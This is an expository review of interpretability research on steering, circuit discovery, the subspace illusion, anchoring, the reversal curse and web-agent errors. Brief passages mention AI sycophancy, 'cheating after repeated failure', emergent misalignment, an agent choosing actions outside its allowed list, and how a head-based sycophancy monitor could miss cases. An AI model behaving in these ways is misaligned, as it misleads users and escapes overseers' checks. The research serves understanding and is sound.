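Before running the held-out tests, the team fixed six predictions for each model and set a pass mark for every prediction but one. Of the 29 predictions with a pass mark, 23 passed. Four of the six that fell short were for Gemma, where the layers chosen in advance were not the best ones. The total is a poor measure of how well steering works, because the pass marks differed between models and three of the predictions for Phi were that interventions would fail. Those three predictions show that the team already expected Phi to resist intervention.

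### Why Phi-4 resists

The size of the wrong sign's lead explains much of the difference. On Phi's determinant errors in the first batch, the wrong sign was ahead by a median of 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to 1. The medians were mostly between 5.5 and 7.5 logits in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and lower in Mistral. On determinants, steering moved Phi by an average of 8.8 logits and Llama by 4.5, but the wrong sign usually stayed ahead in Phi.

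Phi also writes the sign redundantly. About 15 of its MLPs push toward the wrong sign, and the two that the team steered supply only 19 percent of the MLPs' total push on determinants. Yet when the team replaced the outputs of the top 15 with averages, the lead fell by only 1.34 logits. Other components may have compensated. The averages may also still push toward minus, since Phi wrote minus in most of these solutions.

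Phi is a doubtful example of a well-located behavior, however. The logit lens and the direct contributions had pointed to five layers as important, but ablating them lowered the lead on held-out determinant errors by 0.19 logits, while ablating five random layers lowered it by 2.70. The ablation therefore did not confirm that the identified layers matter. The result is good evidence that such readings can't predict control, but weaker evidence that steering can fail at a site that interventions have already confirmed.

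Agarwal and colleagues conclude that subtraction works better on stamps than on amplifiers. Their results contradict this, because Llama has the clearest amplifier and also the highest flip rate on integrals.

### When later layers compensate

An ablation can have little effect because of redundancy or self-repair. Suppose five layers each add 3 logits to the wrong sign, for a total of 15. With redundancy alone, removing one layer leaves the others' contributions unchanged, so 12 logits remain and the model still writes the wrong sign. In self-repair, the remaining layers' contributions change to compensate. If one increases from 3 to 5, the total falls only to 14, and the removed layer looks even less important.

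McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at a time and compared the direct contributions of all later layers before and after. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less after the ablation.

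These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both the output and the changes in later layers.

One existing explanation for backups was dropout, a training method that rewards them by randomly switching off parts of a network. But this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes damages a component, with a similar effect. They studied whole layers in one model, so they could not say which heads respond or what those heads respond to.

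The sign experiments give weak evidence of self-repair. On Qwen's held-out determinant errors, ablating the most important single layer lowered the lead by 0.46 logits, while ablating five layers together lowered it by 2.52. That is more than five times the largest single effect, as one would expect if the layers partly compensate for each other. But self-repair is a poor explanation for the failure to steer Phi. The steered layers were 37 and 39, and 39 is Phi's last layer, so almost nothing after them could compensate.

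### Predicting control

The results for Phi suggest comparing the lead with the effect of a small dose:

dose needed = lead / reduction in the lead per unit of dose

If the wrong sign is ahead by 18 logits and a dose of 1 lowers the lead by 1.5, the estimated dose needed to erase the lead is 12. Agarwal and colleagues tested this method on a few of Phi's errors, estimating a separate dose for each. Steering both layers flipped 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors. The estimated dose was often too small because large doses had only about half to two thirds of the effect predicted from the small dose.

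In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested small doses on a larger scale. They built 3,000 sets of questions, each about one fact or reasoning problem, and computed steering directions for each set. They counted steering as effective if it changed the model's preference between a right and a wrong answer by more than 95 percent of random directions did. They also checked whether steering damaged answers to related questions or unrelated abilities.

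They scored each forecast by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen effective case above an ineffective one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Qwen3-1.7B, a forecast based on the model's initial preferences, the layer and the steering method scored 0.66. Adding measures of how clearly the activations separated the two answers raised this to 0.68. Adding the response to a dose of 0.1 raised it to 0.80 for doses of 0.25 and 0.5. The small dose improved predictions of damage to related questions even more, raising the score from 0.57 to 0.84.

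A small dose is a weaker version of the same intervention, so it should predict the result better than location does. Jing and colleagues used two small doses to choose a final dose or to leave the model alone, compared with 26 trials for a full search. On 100 held-out question sets, damage to related questions was about 2 percent with this method and between 5 and 6 percent with a fixed dose.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) gives more reason to expect that control can be predicted without any intervention. It reports that simple measures of how well the activations used to build a steering vector separate are consistently correlated with how well the vector works. A correlation across many vectors can still have clear exceptions, such as the nearly perfect sycophancy probe that Genadi and colleagues trained on Gemma's residual stream, whose direction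 was useless for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes predicting steerability from a description of the behavior alone as a long-term goal.

Even a good forecast of how steering affects a model may not predict what the model will write. Jing and colleagues forecast steering's effect on the preference between two given answers, and the best direction was effective in only 13.1 percent of cases, compared with 9.5 percent for random directions. When the models wrote their own answers, steering changed the text but did not reliably correct wrong answers.

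## When the located circuit is not specific or not unique

Ablating a circuit can stop a behavior even if the circuit is not specific to that behavior or is not the only one that would pass the test. The model may need the same components for almost everything it does, in which case the ablation reveals little about how the model produces the behavior. A different set of components might also have passed the same test.

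### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary task, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in the prompt, and easy and hard science exam questions. Each task had 1,000 prompts for finding circuits and 200 others for testing them. They used two discovery methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate patching effects from gradients.

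For each prompt, they kept the 10 percent of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these per-prompt circuits. They then measured

reuse = average share of a per-prompt circuit that belongs to the task circuit

Reuse for a prompt is the share of its circuit's components that are also in the task circuit. If 17 of 20 are, reuse is 85 percent. With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as components, median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6 percent for EAP-IG and 78.4 percent for RelP. On most tasks, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating the same number of random components.

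To find out whether the damage was specific to the task, they computed

specificity gap = accuracy drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, while ablating the other five circuits one at a time lowers it by 50, 55, 60, 60 and 65 points. The average of those five is 58, so the gap is only 2 points, and the addition circuit is hardly more important to addition than the others. If the other circuits had lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points, the gap would be 50 points.

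The average gap was 0.7 points for EAP-IG and 5.4 for RelP. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave similar gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

The size of the components explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. A per-prompt circuit contains about 24 components, and in every task the circuits found with EAP-IG included at least 20 MLP blocks on average. The circuits therefore had to overlap heavily, and ablating any of them removed most of the model's MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, attention heads made up more of each circuit, but 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks. One of the three common heads was an attention sink, which is useful for any text.

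Circuits of individual MLP neurons showed the opposite pattern, with gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP but median reuse of only 3.9 and 4.5 percent. The few neurons that recurred still mattered on most tasks. Sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

Results on the John and Mary task suggest one reason for the low reuse. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100 percent, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. However, the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, a much narrower task, also worked on new sentences, so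 low reuse is not inevitable.

The circuits also depended heavily on the discovery method. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

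### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that a task can have many valid circuits, so two methods may disagree without either being wrong. They worked mainly with GPT-2 and defined a circuit as a set of connections between components. Their search uses gradient descent to choose a small set of connections that can do the task when all others are set to zero. It also favors sets whose removal stops the rest of the network from doing the task. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

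For the John and Mary task, this produced circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections. Both always scored the right name above the wrong one, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of those in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, although average accuracy was 99.6 percent. Without the penalty, 20 connections appeared in every circuit, so the penalty is not the only source of the variation.

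Chen and colleagues say that these circuits all operate in the normal model, unlike the backup components involved in self-repair. Their results cast some doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit, the remaining network scored 46 percent, about chance, even though it still contained all of the second circuit except the 96 connections the two circuits share. Either those 96 were essential, or the other remaining connections interfered with the second circuit. Either way, the second circuit could not do the task by itself inside the rest of the network.

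The overlap also depends on the search objective. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between two runs was 6 percent when the circuit only had to predict the right name and 34 percent when it had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for all tokens. Chen and colleagues think the stricter objective adds connections irrelevant to the task. But it may also exclude circuits that reach the right answer in a way the full model does not.

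They also found a common core of 11 connections that appeared in every circuit. These 11 scored over 90 percent by themselves, and three of them alone scored 86.7 percent. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but when the search excluded all three, it found no circuit above 80 percent accuracy on the whole task. It succeeded only after the team split the prompts by the order of the names. The evidence is therefore stronger against a unique circuit than against a common core.

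### Apparent specialization

Two circuits with different connections may still do the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task. The model reads five random words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The experimenters drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

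ACDC found different circuits for different frequency bands, and larger ones for rarer words, but this does not show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band also helped with words from the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits. The paper calls this pattern "phantom specialization" and suggests that small differences in the data affect which of several redundant connections ACDC keeps.

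A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect real specialization. To check this, the experimenters trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also couldn't detect specialization at particular token positions or in features within a component.

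According to the paper, many studies select certain connections for a circuit but then evaluate it with every outgoing connection of the components involved. In the paper's experiments, these extra connections raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

### Circuits for individual prompts

Changing a prompt's structure may matter more than changing how common its words are. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each John and Mary prompt, using both orders of the names and 15 wordings. Their method, ACC++, starts with a head that promotes the right answer and identifies the signals from earlier components that make that head attend where it does. It removes these signals, strongest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold,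 then repeats this for the heads that wrote the signals. The method needs only one run of the model and no second prompt.

The circuits formed two clusters in GPT-2, based on the order of the names, and a larger number of smaller clusters in Pythia-160M, based on the wording. Both GPT-2 clusters used head 9 in layer 9 to copy the correct name, but the signals that guided the head's attention pointed in partly opposite directions.

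In the prompt *Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to*, four earlier heads wrote a signal at *Kelly* that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name came first, the model's labels described more general kinds of parallel structure. Only 63 percent of GPT-2's signals had labels that fit better than chance in a statistical test. Franco and colleagues also found that mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but with partly different signals.

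These results show more systematic variation than the copying experiments did. But Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one kind of prompt works on the other, so they can't rule out that some of the differences are phantom specialization.

### The subspace illusion

A patch can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for patches that change an activation only along one direction v of length 1:

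patched activation = original + (v·source − v·original)v

Here *source* is the activation from the other prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns v by gradient descent so that the patch changes the answer as intended.

Their simplest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The first value has no effect on the output, the second could have an effect but is always 0, and the third carries the input.

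Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation for 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This makes the direction look like the place where the network stores its input, even though the third value, which actually stores it, is still 1. The second value changed only because the first value differs between the two inputs and the direction combines them. Patching either of these two values alone would have left the output at 1.

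MLPs provide plenty of room for this illusion. In GPT-2 small, each MLP converts 3,072 neuron activations into a vector with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 perpendicular directions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction in the layer 8 MLP that represents which name comes first in the John and Mary task. They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's lead, with 100 percent meaning no lead and higher values meaning that the wrong name was ahead. They did the same for the residual stream after that layer:

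| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the MLP, the ignored part of the direction is the part that has no effect on the MLP's output. For the residual stream, it is the part that the main name-copying heads do not use to direct their attention. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on the ignored part, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the right name's lead. A direction with a stronger effect existed even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so a successful patch does not require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

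The residual stream direction passed the same checks, and heads that carry information about name order write to it. This direction may also explain part of Franco and colleagues' result more simply. If a single direction represents name order, with opposite signs for the two orders, head 9 would receive opposite signals without the model using two separate mechanisms.

The illusion could also explain why ROME can edit facts in layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with changes along single directions. The approximation often worked well, but it had almost no effect once they removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output.

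### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such directions illusions. They argue that a real representation spread over many neurons will usually include parts that later computation ignores. A direction could therefore be real even if it loses its effect when those parts are removed.

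They support this by applying the test to the third value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the input. Removing the ignored part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct answer seems to fail the test.

This calculation uses the shortened vector, but the patch is defined for a direction of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length makes the output exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse. The illusory direction also gives 5, because removing its ignored part leaves a vector that points the same way as the shortened one. The test therefore can't tell the two directions apart in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is not enough by itself.

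Their second objection is that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that a percentage reduction can exaggerate a tiny change. For example, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the lead without changing the answer. But GPT-2's average lead on this task was about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7 percent reduction is roughly 1.6 logits, which is a lot for one direction in one layer.

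They also criticize a separate experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and did not test it on others. A direction trained this way may only produce one particular answer. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the John and Mary experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

The two groups are partly asking different questions. Wu and colleagues regard any direction with a causal effect as a discovery about the network, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn how the network can respond. The result for the whole MLP matters more for explaining what GPT-2 normally does, because patching the whole MLP introduces only values that it computes on the other prompt.

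### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, extend this comparison to learned directions in general. They prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation

effect of the whole = effect of one part + effect of the rest

If patching the whole activation moves the answer by 4 logits and patching only a learned direction moves it by 12, the rest of the activation must move it back by about 8. Training that rewards a larger effect will favor directions that have more effect than the whole activation, whether or not they represent the concept more cleanly.

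In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching along a direction that DAS learned just before the output changed the model's judgment of a movie review three times as much as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training goal, from making the new answer as likely as possible to matching the effect of patching the whole activation. This removed most of the excess across 14 models. In earlier layers, DAS also found effects in places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. By this standard, even the effect of the residual stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, at 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent for the whole activation.

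### Controls for claims about a circuit

Several controls follow from these experiments:

- **Specificity:** Researchers should ablate the circuit on other tasks and ablate other tasks' circuits on the behavior. The label-swapped prompts in the sycophancy experiments are a narrower control of this kind.
- **Consistency:** They should measure how much of the circuit recurs on individual prompts and report each prompt format separately. An average can hide two groups of prompts that use different components.
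- **Uniqueness:** They should repeat the search with different random seeds and another method, and penalize overlap with the first circuit. If a different circuit also passes, the first is "a circuit" for the behavior rather than "the circuit".
- **Different mechanisms:** Before concluding that two circuits work differently, they should test each on the other's prompts while keeping only the selected connections.
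- **Learned directions:** They should compare the direction's effect on held-out prompts with that of patching the whole activation.

The purpose determines which controls matter most. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy by silencing a few heads needs to know what else those heads do, but does not need to show that the circuit is unique. Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to detect sycophancy by monitoring the same heads, because the monitor would miss cases where other components produce the sycophancy.

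## What makes a behavior easy or hard to trace

Controls like these take a lot of work, so it helps to know in advance which behaviors are likely to repay it. Five conditions seem to make tracing easier:

- The behavior shows at a single token, so a logit difference can measure it.
- A minimal pair of prompts switches it on and off.
- It recurs reliably in a model with public weights.
- Its name covers one process.
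- Few components carry it.

Researchers can't check the last condition before they trace a behavior, so it may explain why a trace succeeded but doesn't help them choose which behaviors to study.

The table gives rough ratings of twelve behaviors against the conditions. A behavior counts as well traced only if interventions support an account of the steps that produce it; finding a vector that changes the output is not enough.

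| Behavior | One token | Minimal pair | Recurs in open model | One process | Few components | How well traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Well |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Well |
| Adopting a user's stated answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In Llama | Well |
| Drifting after a repeated word | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Well, up to the drift |
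| Learning a task from examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Refusing a request | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | Partly |
| Inventing facts about unfamiliar names | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Partly |
| Emergent misalignment | No | Two models | Yes | Doubtful | In one model | Partly |
| Writing a wrong sign | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Not in Phi-4 | Poorly |
| Ranking 9.11 above 9.8 | Yes | No | Partly | Unclear | Disputed | Poorly |
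| Printing a wrong emoji for a seahorse | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown | Poorly |
| Cheating after repeated failure | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | Poorly |

Twelve cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are a biased sample because researchers are more likely to publish a trace that worked. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) points out a related problem, that most steering studies look at a narrow range of behaviors. It compares 50 behaviors, from pirate personas to deception and punctuation.

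With that caution, having a minimal pair seems to matter more for tracing a behavior than having the behavior show at a single token. Of the four poorly traced behaviors, three lack a usable pair, but only two don't show at a single token.

### Cases that do not fit

Drifting after a repeated word and emergent misalignment both extend over long stretches of text, but researchers made progress on each by finding a quantity inside the network that could stand in for the behavior. For repeated words, it was the length of the vector at the repeated token, and for misalignment, it was the position along a direction. Tracing a behavior is easier when it occurs at a single token, but this isn't necessary as long as researchers can find a number that rises and falls with the behavior. They also need to test whether changing that number changes the behavior, because a repair that shortens the vectors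 might not stop the drift.

Emergent misalignment also had no minimal pair of prompts, but comparing the same model before and after narrow fine-tuning isolated the change better than two prompts would have.

The wrong signs, by contrast, occur at one known token in open models, but no small edit to the calculation turns them off. A correct solution to another problem differs from the faulty one almost everywhere, so a researcher can compare averages but can't patch between two nearly identical runs.

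The seahorse emoji error looks easier to trace than its place in the table suggests. It occurred in models with public weights, and a request for a horse emoji would make a good minimal pair with the original prompt, but the published explanation doesn't include the obvious patching experiments.

A common problem is that one name covers several processes, which researchers often discover only by tracing the behavior, as they did with refusal and in-context learning. They can check for this without steering by comparing the activation differences from individual training examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering is more reliable when these differences point in similar directions. Suppose half the examples of a behavior give the difference (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1). The average, (0.5, 0.5), has a cosine similarity of only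 0.71 with either, and a researcher who sees only the average would miss the split.

The check works only one way. The same thesis found that differently worded prompts produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well, so finding two directions doesn't prove that there are two processes. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* found a link between separable activations and successful steering across model families, even after controlling for major confounders. Both results are about controlling a behavior, which can work without explaining how the model produces it.

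The name given to a behavior can also suggest a process that isn't there. Researchers have traced some apparent motives to ambiguous instructions by changing the prompt, so simple behavioral controls should come before any search inside the network.

### Anchoring as a contest between two answers

If someone hears that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then guesses a pelican's weight in kilograms, the guess may be closer to 114 than it would have been otherwise. Psychologists have studied this effect, called anchoring, since the 1970s. Huang, Bie and colleagues found it in all 11 language models they tested in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025). They asked each question many times, either with different anchors or with and without an anchor, and counted the question as anchored if the answers differed reliably and by a large enough amount. Depending on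 the model, 22 to 61 percent of the questions were anchored, and two reasoning models had the lowest rates.

An open-ended estimate is awkward to trace because the number may take several tokens and there is no particular wrong answer to compare with the right one. Huang and colleagues tried activation patching on ten questions in Llama 3.1 8B. The anchor's tokens mattered only before the middle layers, and they did not clearly matter more than the words naming what the model had to estimate.

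Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. In one, the right answer was 27 days, the low anchor was 15 and the high anchor was 49. The options included these three numbers and others between the anchors. Each prompt began with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that contained one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of X's with the same number of tokens replaced the anchor. The team then measured

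m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor's option

and subtracted its value on the control prompt from its value on the anchored one. High anchors lowered m by an average of 7.1 in the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.3 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Because anchoring now had a single answer token, an aligned minimal pair and a differentiable metric, m, the team could use attribution patching to rank every connection between components. To test the top-ranked connections, they ran the control prompt with those connections unchanged and all others set to their values from the anchored prompt. They repeated this for sets of different sizes and summarized how much of the original m each set preserved. The best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97 out of 1, while random sets scored about 0.25 to 0.33. Rankings of whole components scored no higher than 0.71, so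 the effect seems to depend more on particular connections between components than on a few biased heads.

The circuits for low and high anchors appear to be closely related. About two thirds of the top 5 percent of connections were the same for both. A circuit for one kind of anchor also had a summary score of at least 0.93 on the other kind. Small circuits carried over less evenly. In the assistant version of Qwen, the 5 percent circuit for high anchors slightly overshot the full effect (1.07), but the one for low anchors recovered only 0.46 of it.

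Even 5 percent of the connections is more than ten thousand, because these models have hundreds of heads and each can pass information to every head in later layers. The ranking does not show what any of these connections does. Anchoring can now be measured and roughly located, but there is no account of its steps comparable to the one for choosing a later year.

The new format also changed what the team was measuring. If a high anchor of 49 moved probability from an option of 20 to one of 35, the model's estimate would rise, but m might not change. The team checked how well the fall in m tracked the shift in the average estimate across questions. For high anchors, the rank correlation was about 0.75 in the base models but only 0.18 in the assistant version of Llama, so m is evidently a poor measure of anchoring in that model.

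The number of answer options also mattered. In the assistant version of Qwen, low anchors lowered the estimate and high anchors raised it on 66 percent of questions with nine options, but on only 2 percent with two options. A question with only two options would have been easier to analyze, but it would have nearly eliminated the behavior.

The multiple-choice format may have another drawback, which the experiments don't address. The anchor is always among the options, so the model could simply match the number in the slot-machine sentence to the same number in the list, which it couldn't do with an open-ended question. Repeating the test with anchors that are close to an option but not identical to one would show how much of the circuit does this matching.

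Averaging over questions may also mix cases in which the model behaves differently. Owusu and colleagues cite *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026), which found that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong but remain susceptible when their confidence is low, even if they are accurate. Anchoring therefore recurs reliably only on some questions, and a circuit found by averaging over all 100 may not accurately describe how the model answers any one of them.

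### The reversal curse

Unlike anchoring, the reversal curse is something models fail to do, which makes it a different kind of problem for tracing. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The largest version, when trained on sentences that put the description first, supplied the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, it never did, and the right name was no more likely than a random one from the training set. Larger models, paraphrases and extra facts stated in both orders did not help. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact that was written in its prompt.

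"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. The model named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time but named the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order the training data presented the celebrity and the parent.

One explanation for the reversal curse is the training objective. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), a model that learns from "A is B" gets direct practice in predicting B after A, but the reverse question asks for A after B. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this by fine-tuning GLM, a model that can also learn by filling in a blank using the text on both sides, on the same kind of invented facts. Both sizes of GLM scored zero on reversed questions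 when trained with ordinary next-token prediction, but 88 and 74 percent when trained with blank filling. Since the facts and the model were the same, the objective must have made the difference.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to predict hidden words but never hid A, so the models never had to predict A from the rest of the sentence. Reversal accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they ran this test, including one where it had been 100 percent.

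However, the objective can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary transformers to predict the second item of each fact, and showed them many other facts in both directions. When each person had a unique single symbol, the models learned to reverse new facts. The average reciprocal rank of the right answer was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means it always ranked first and 0.5 is the score for always ranking second. When people instead had two-part names that shared first and last parts with others, accuracy was zero.

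Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why a model that learns a fact in one direction may fail to reverse it. A model recognizes a name in its early layers but produces one in its late layers, and it may never connect the two representations of the same person. Names with parts in common also activate some of the same neurons, so learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. A design that predicted whole people rather than tokens restored much of the ability to reverse facts. It worked less well when more names overlapped, as expected if the second reason is right. But the researchers had to build in the location of each person's representation, and they used artificial names, so the experiment shows that these problems can block reversal, but not that they do so in GPT-4.

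The two explanations are compatible. The objective explains why seeing a fact in one order gives the model no direct practice at producing it in the other. The representations may explain why a general rule, which the model could learn from facts it has seen in both orders, doesn't make up for that missing practice.

### Why there may be no circuit to find

A model that never learned to get from B to A may have no circuit for doing so. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) proves this for a simplified one-layer transformer. The transformer's weights act like a table of associations between the words in the prompt and the possible next words. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the entry that leads from Alice to Bob. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" uses the entries that lead from Bob, where Alice scores exactly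 the same as every other candidate wife.

Activation patching cannot be used here in the usual way. The logit difference between Alice and another woman is zero on the question about Bob, and no rewording of the question gives Alice the higher logit. There is therefore no successful run to copy activations from, and computing the normalized score would require dividing by zero. A researcher could put "Alice's husband is Bob" into the prompt and copy activations from that run. This might produce the right answer, but it would show how the model reads a fact from its prompt, not why it fails when the prompt doesn't contain that fact.

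The useful intervention is to change the training data. Ma and colleagues added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. They proved that the one-layer model then learns the reverse association, because the extra sentences change the weights that training produces. In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, success on reversed questions rose from near zero to as much as 50 percent.

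Once a model can reverse facts, researchers have something to trace, though it may not be a reversing operation. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations for a fact and its reverse in models that had learned both. The activations were far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to certain other facts. They infer that the models store the two directions as separate entries, but these tests can't rule out a more complicated link between the entries.

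It is also hard to tell from behavior alone whether a model lacks an ability. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning first they did not consistently recall roughly 25 to 33 percent of them. Models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but not when they only had to pick the answer from a list. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reversed questions.

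Calderon and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is present and the models fail to retrieve it. The results also fit a model that stores each fact in only one direction. For example, a model may have learned that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but be unable to recall the band from the club. If the question lists Oasis as an option, the model can start from the name and check the fact in the order it learned. When it reasons, it can generate candidate bands and check each one. Both methods would lead to correct answers without any circuit for the reverse lookup. The two explanations call for different searches inside the model, and comparing open models on questions with and without the list would be a reasonable place to start.

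### Long tasks, rare behavior and closed models

A web-browsing agent violates several of the conditions at once. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B tasks on live websites and a list of the actions each page allowed. Of the 2,071 actions the model chose, 32.6 percent weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list didn't contain.

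The team could not build good minimal pairs. When they removed Qwen's valid choice from the list, Qwen invented an action only 38 percent of the time. Any change also led to a different page and history, so the two runs were no longer comparable after one step. The relevant part of the input varied too, because in about half of the valid steps Qwen had used the same page element before and could recover it from its own history when the team corrupted the list.

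Adjusting selected heads and MLPs fixed at most 8.9 percent of the invented actions. Yet a linear probe at the end of the prompt could distinguish invented from valid actions fairly well before Qwen wrote anything, ranking a random invented action above a random valid one 80 percent of the time. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85 percent of invented actions and spoiled 7 percent of valid ones, rates that would fix about 277 of every 1,000 actions and break about 47. The direction lost much of its effect after a small change to the list's format, so it offers useful but fragile control and little explanation of the behavior.

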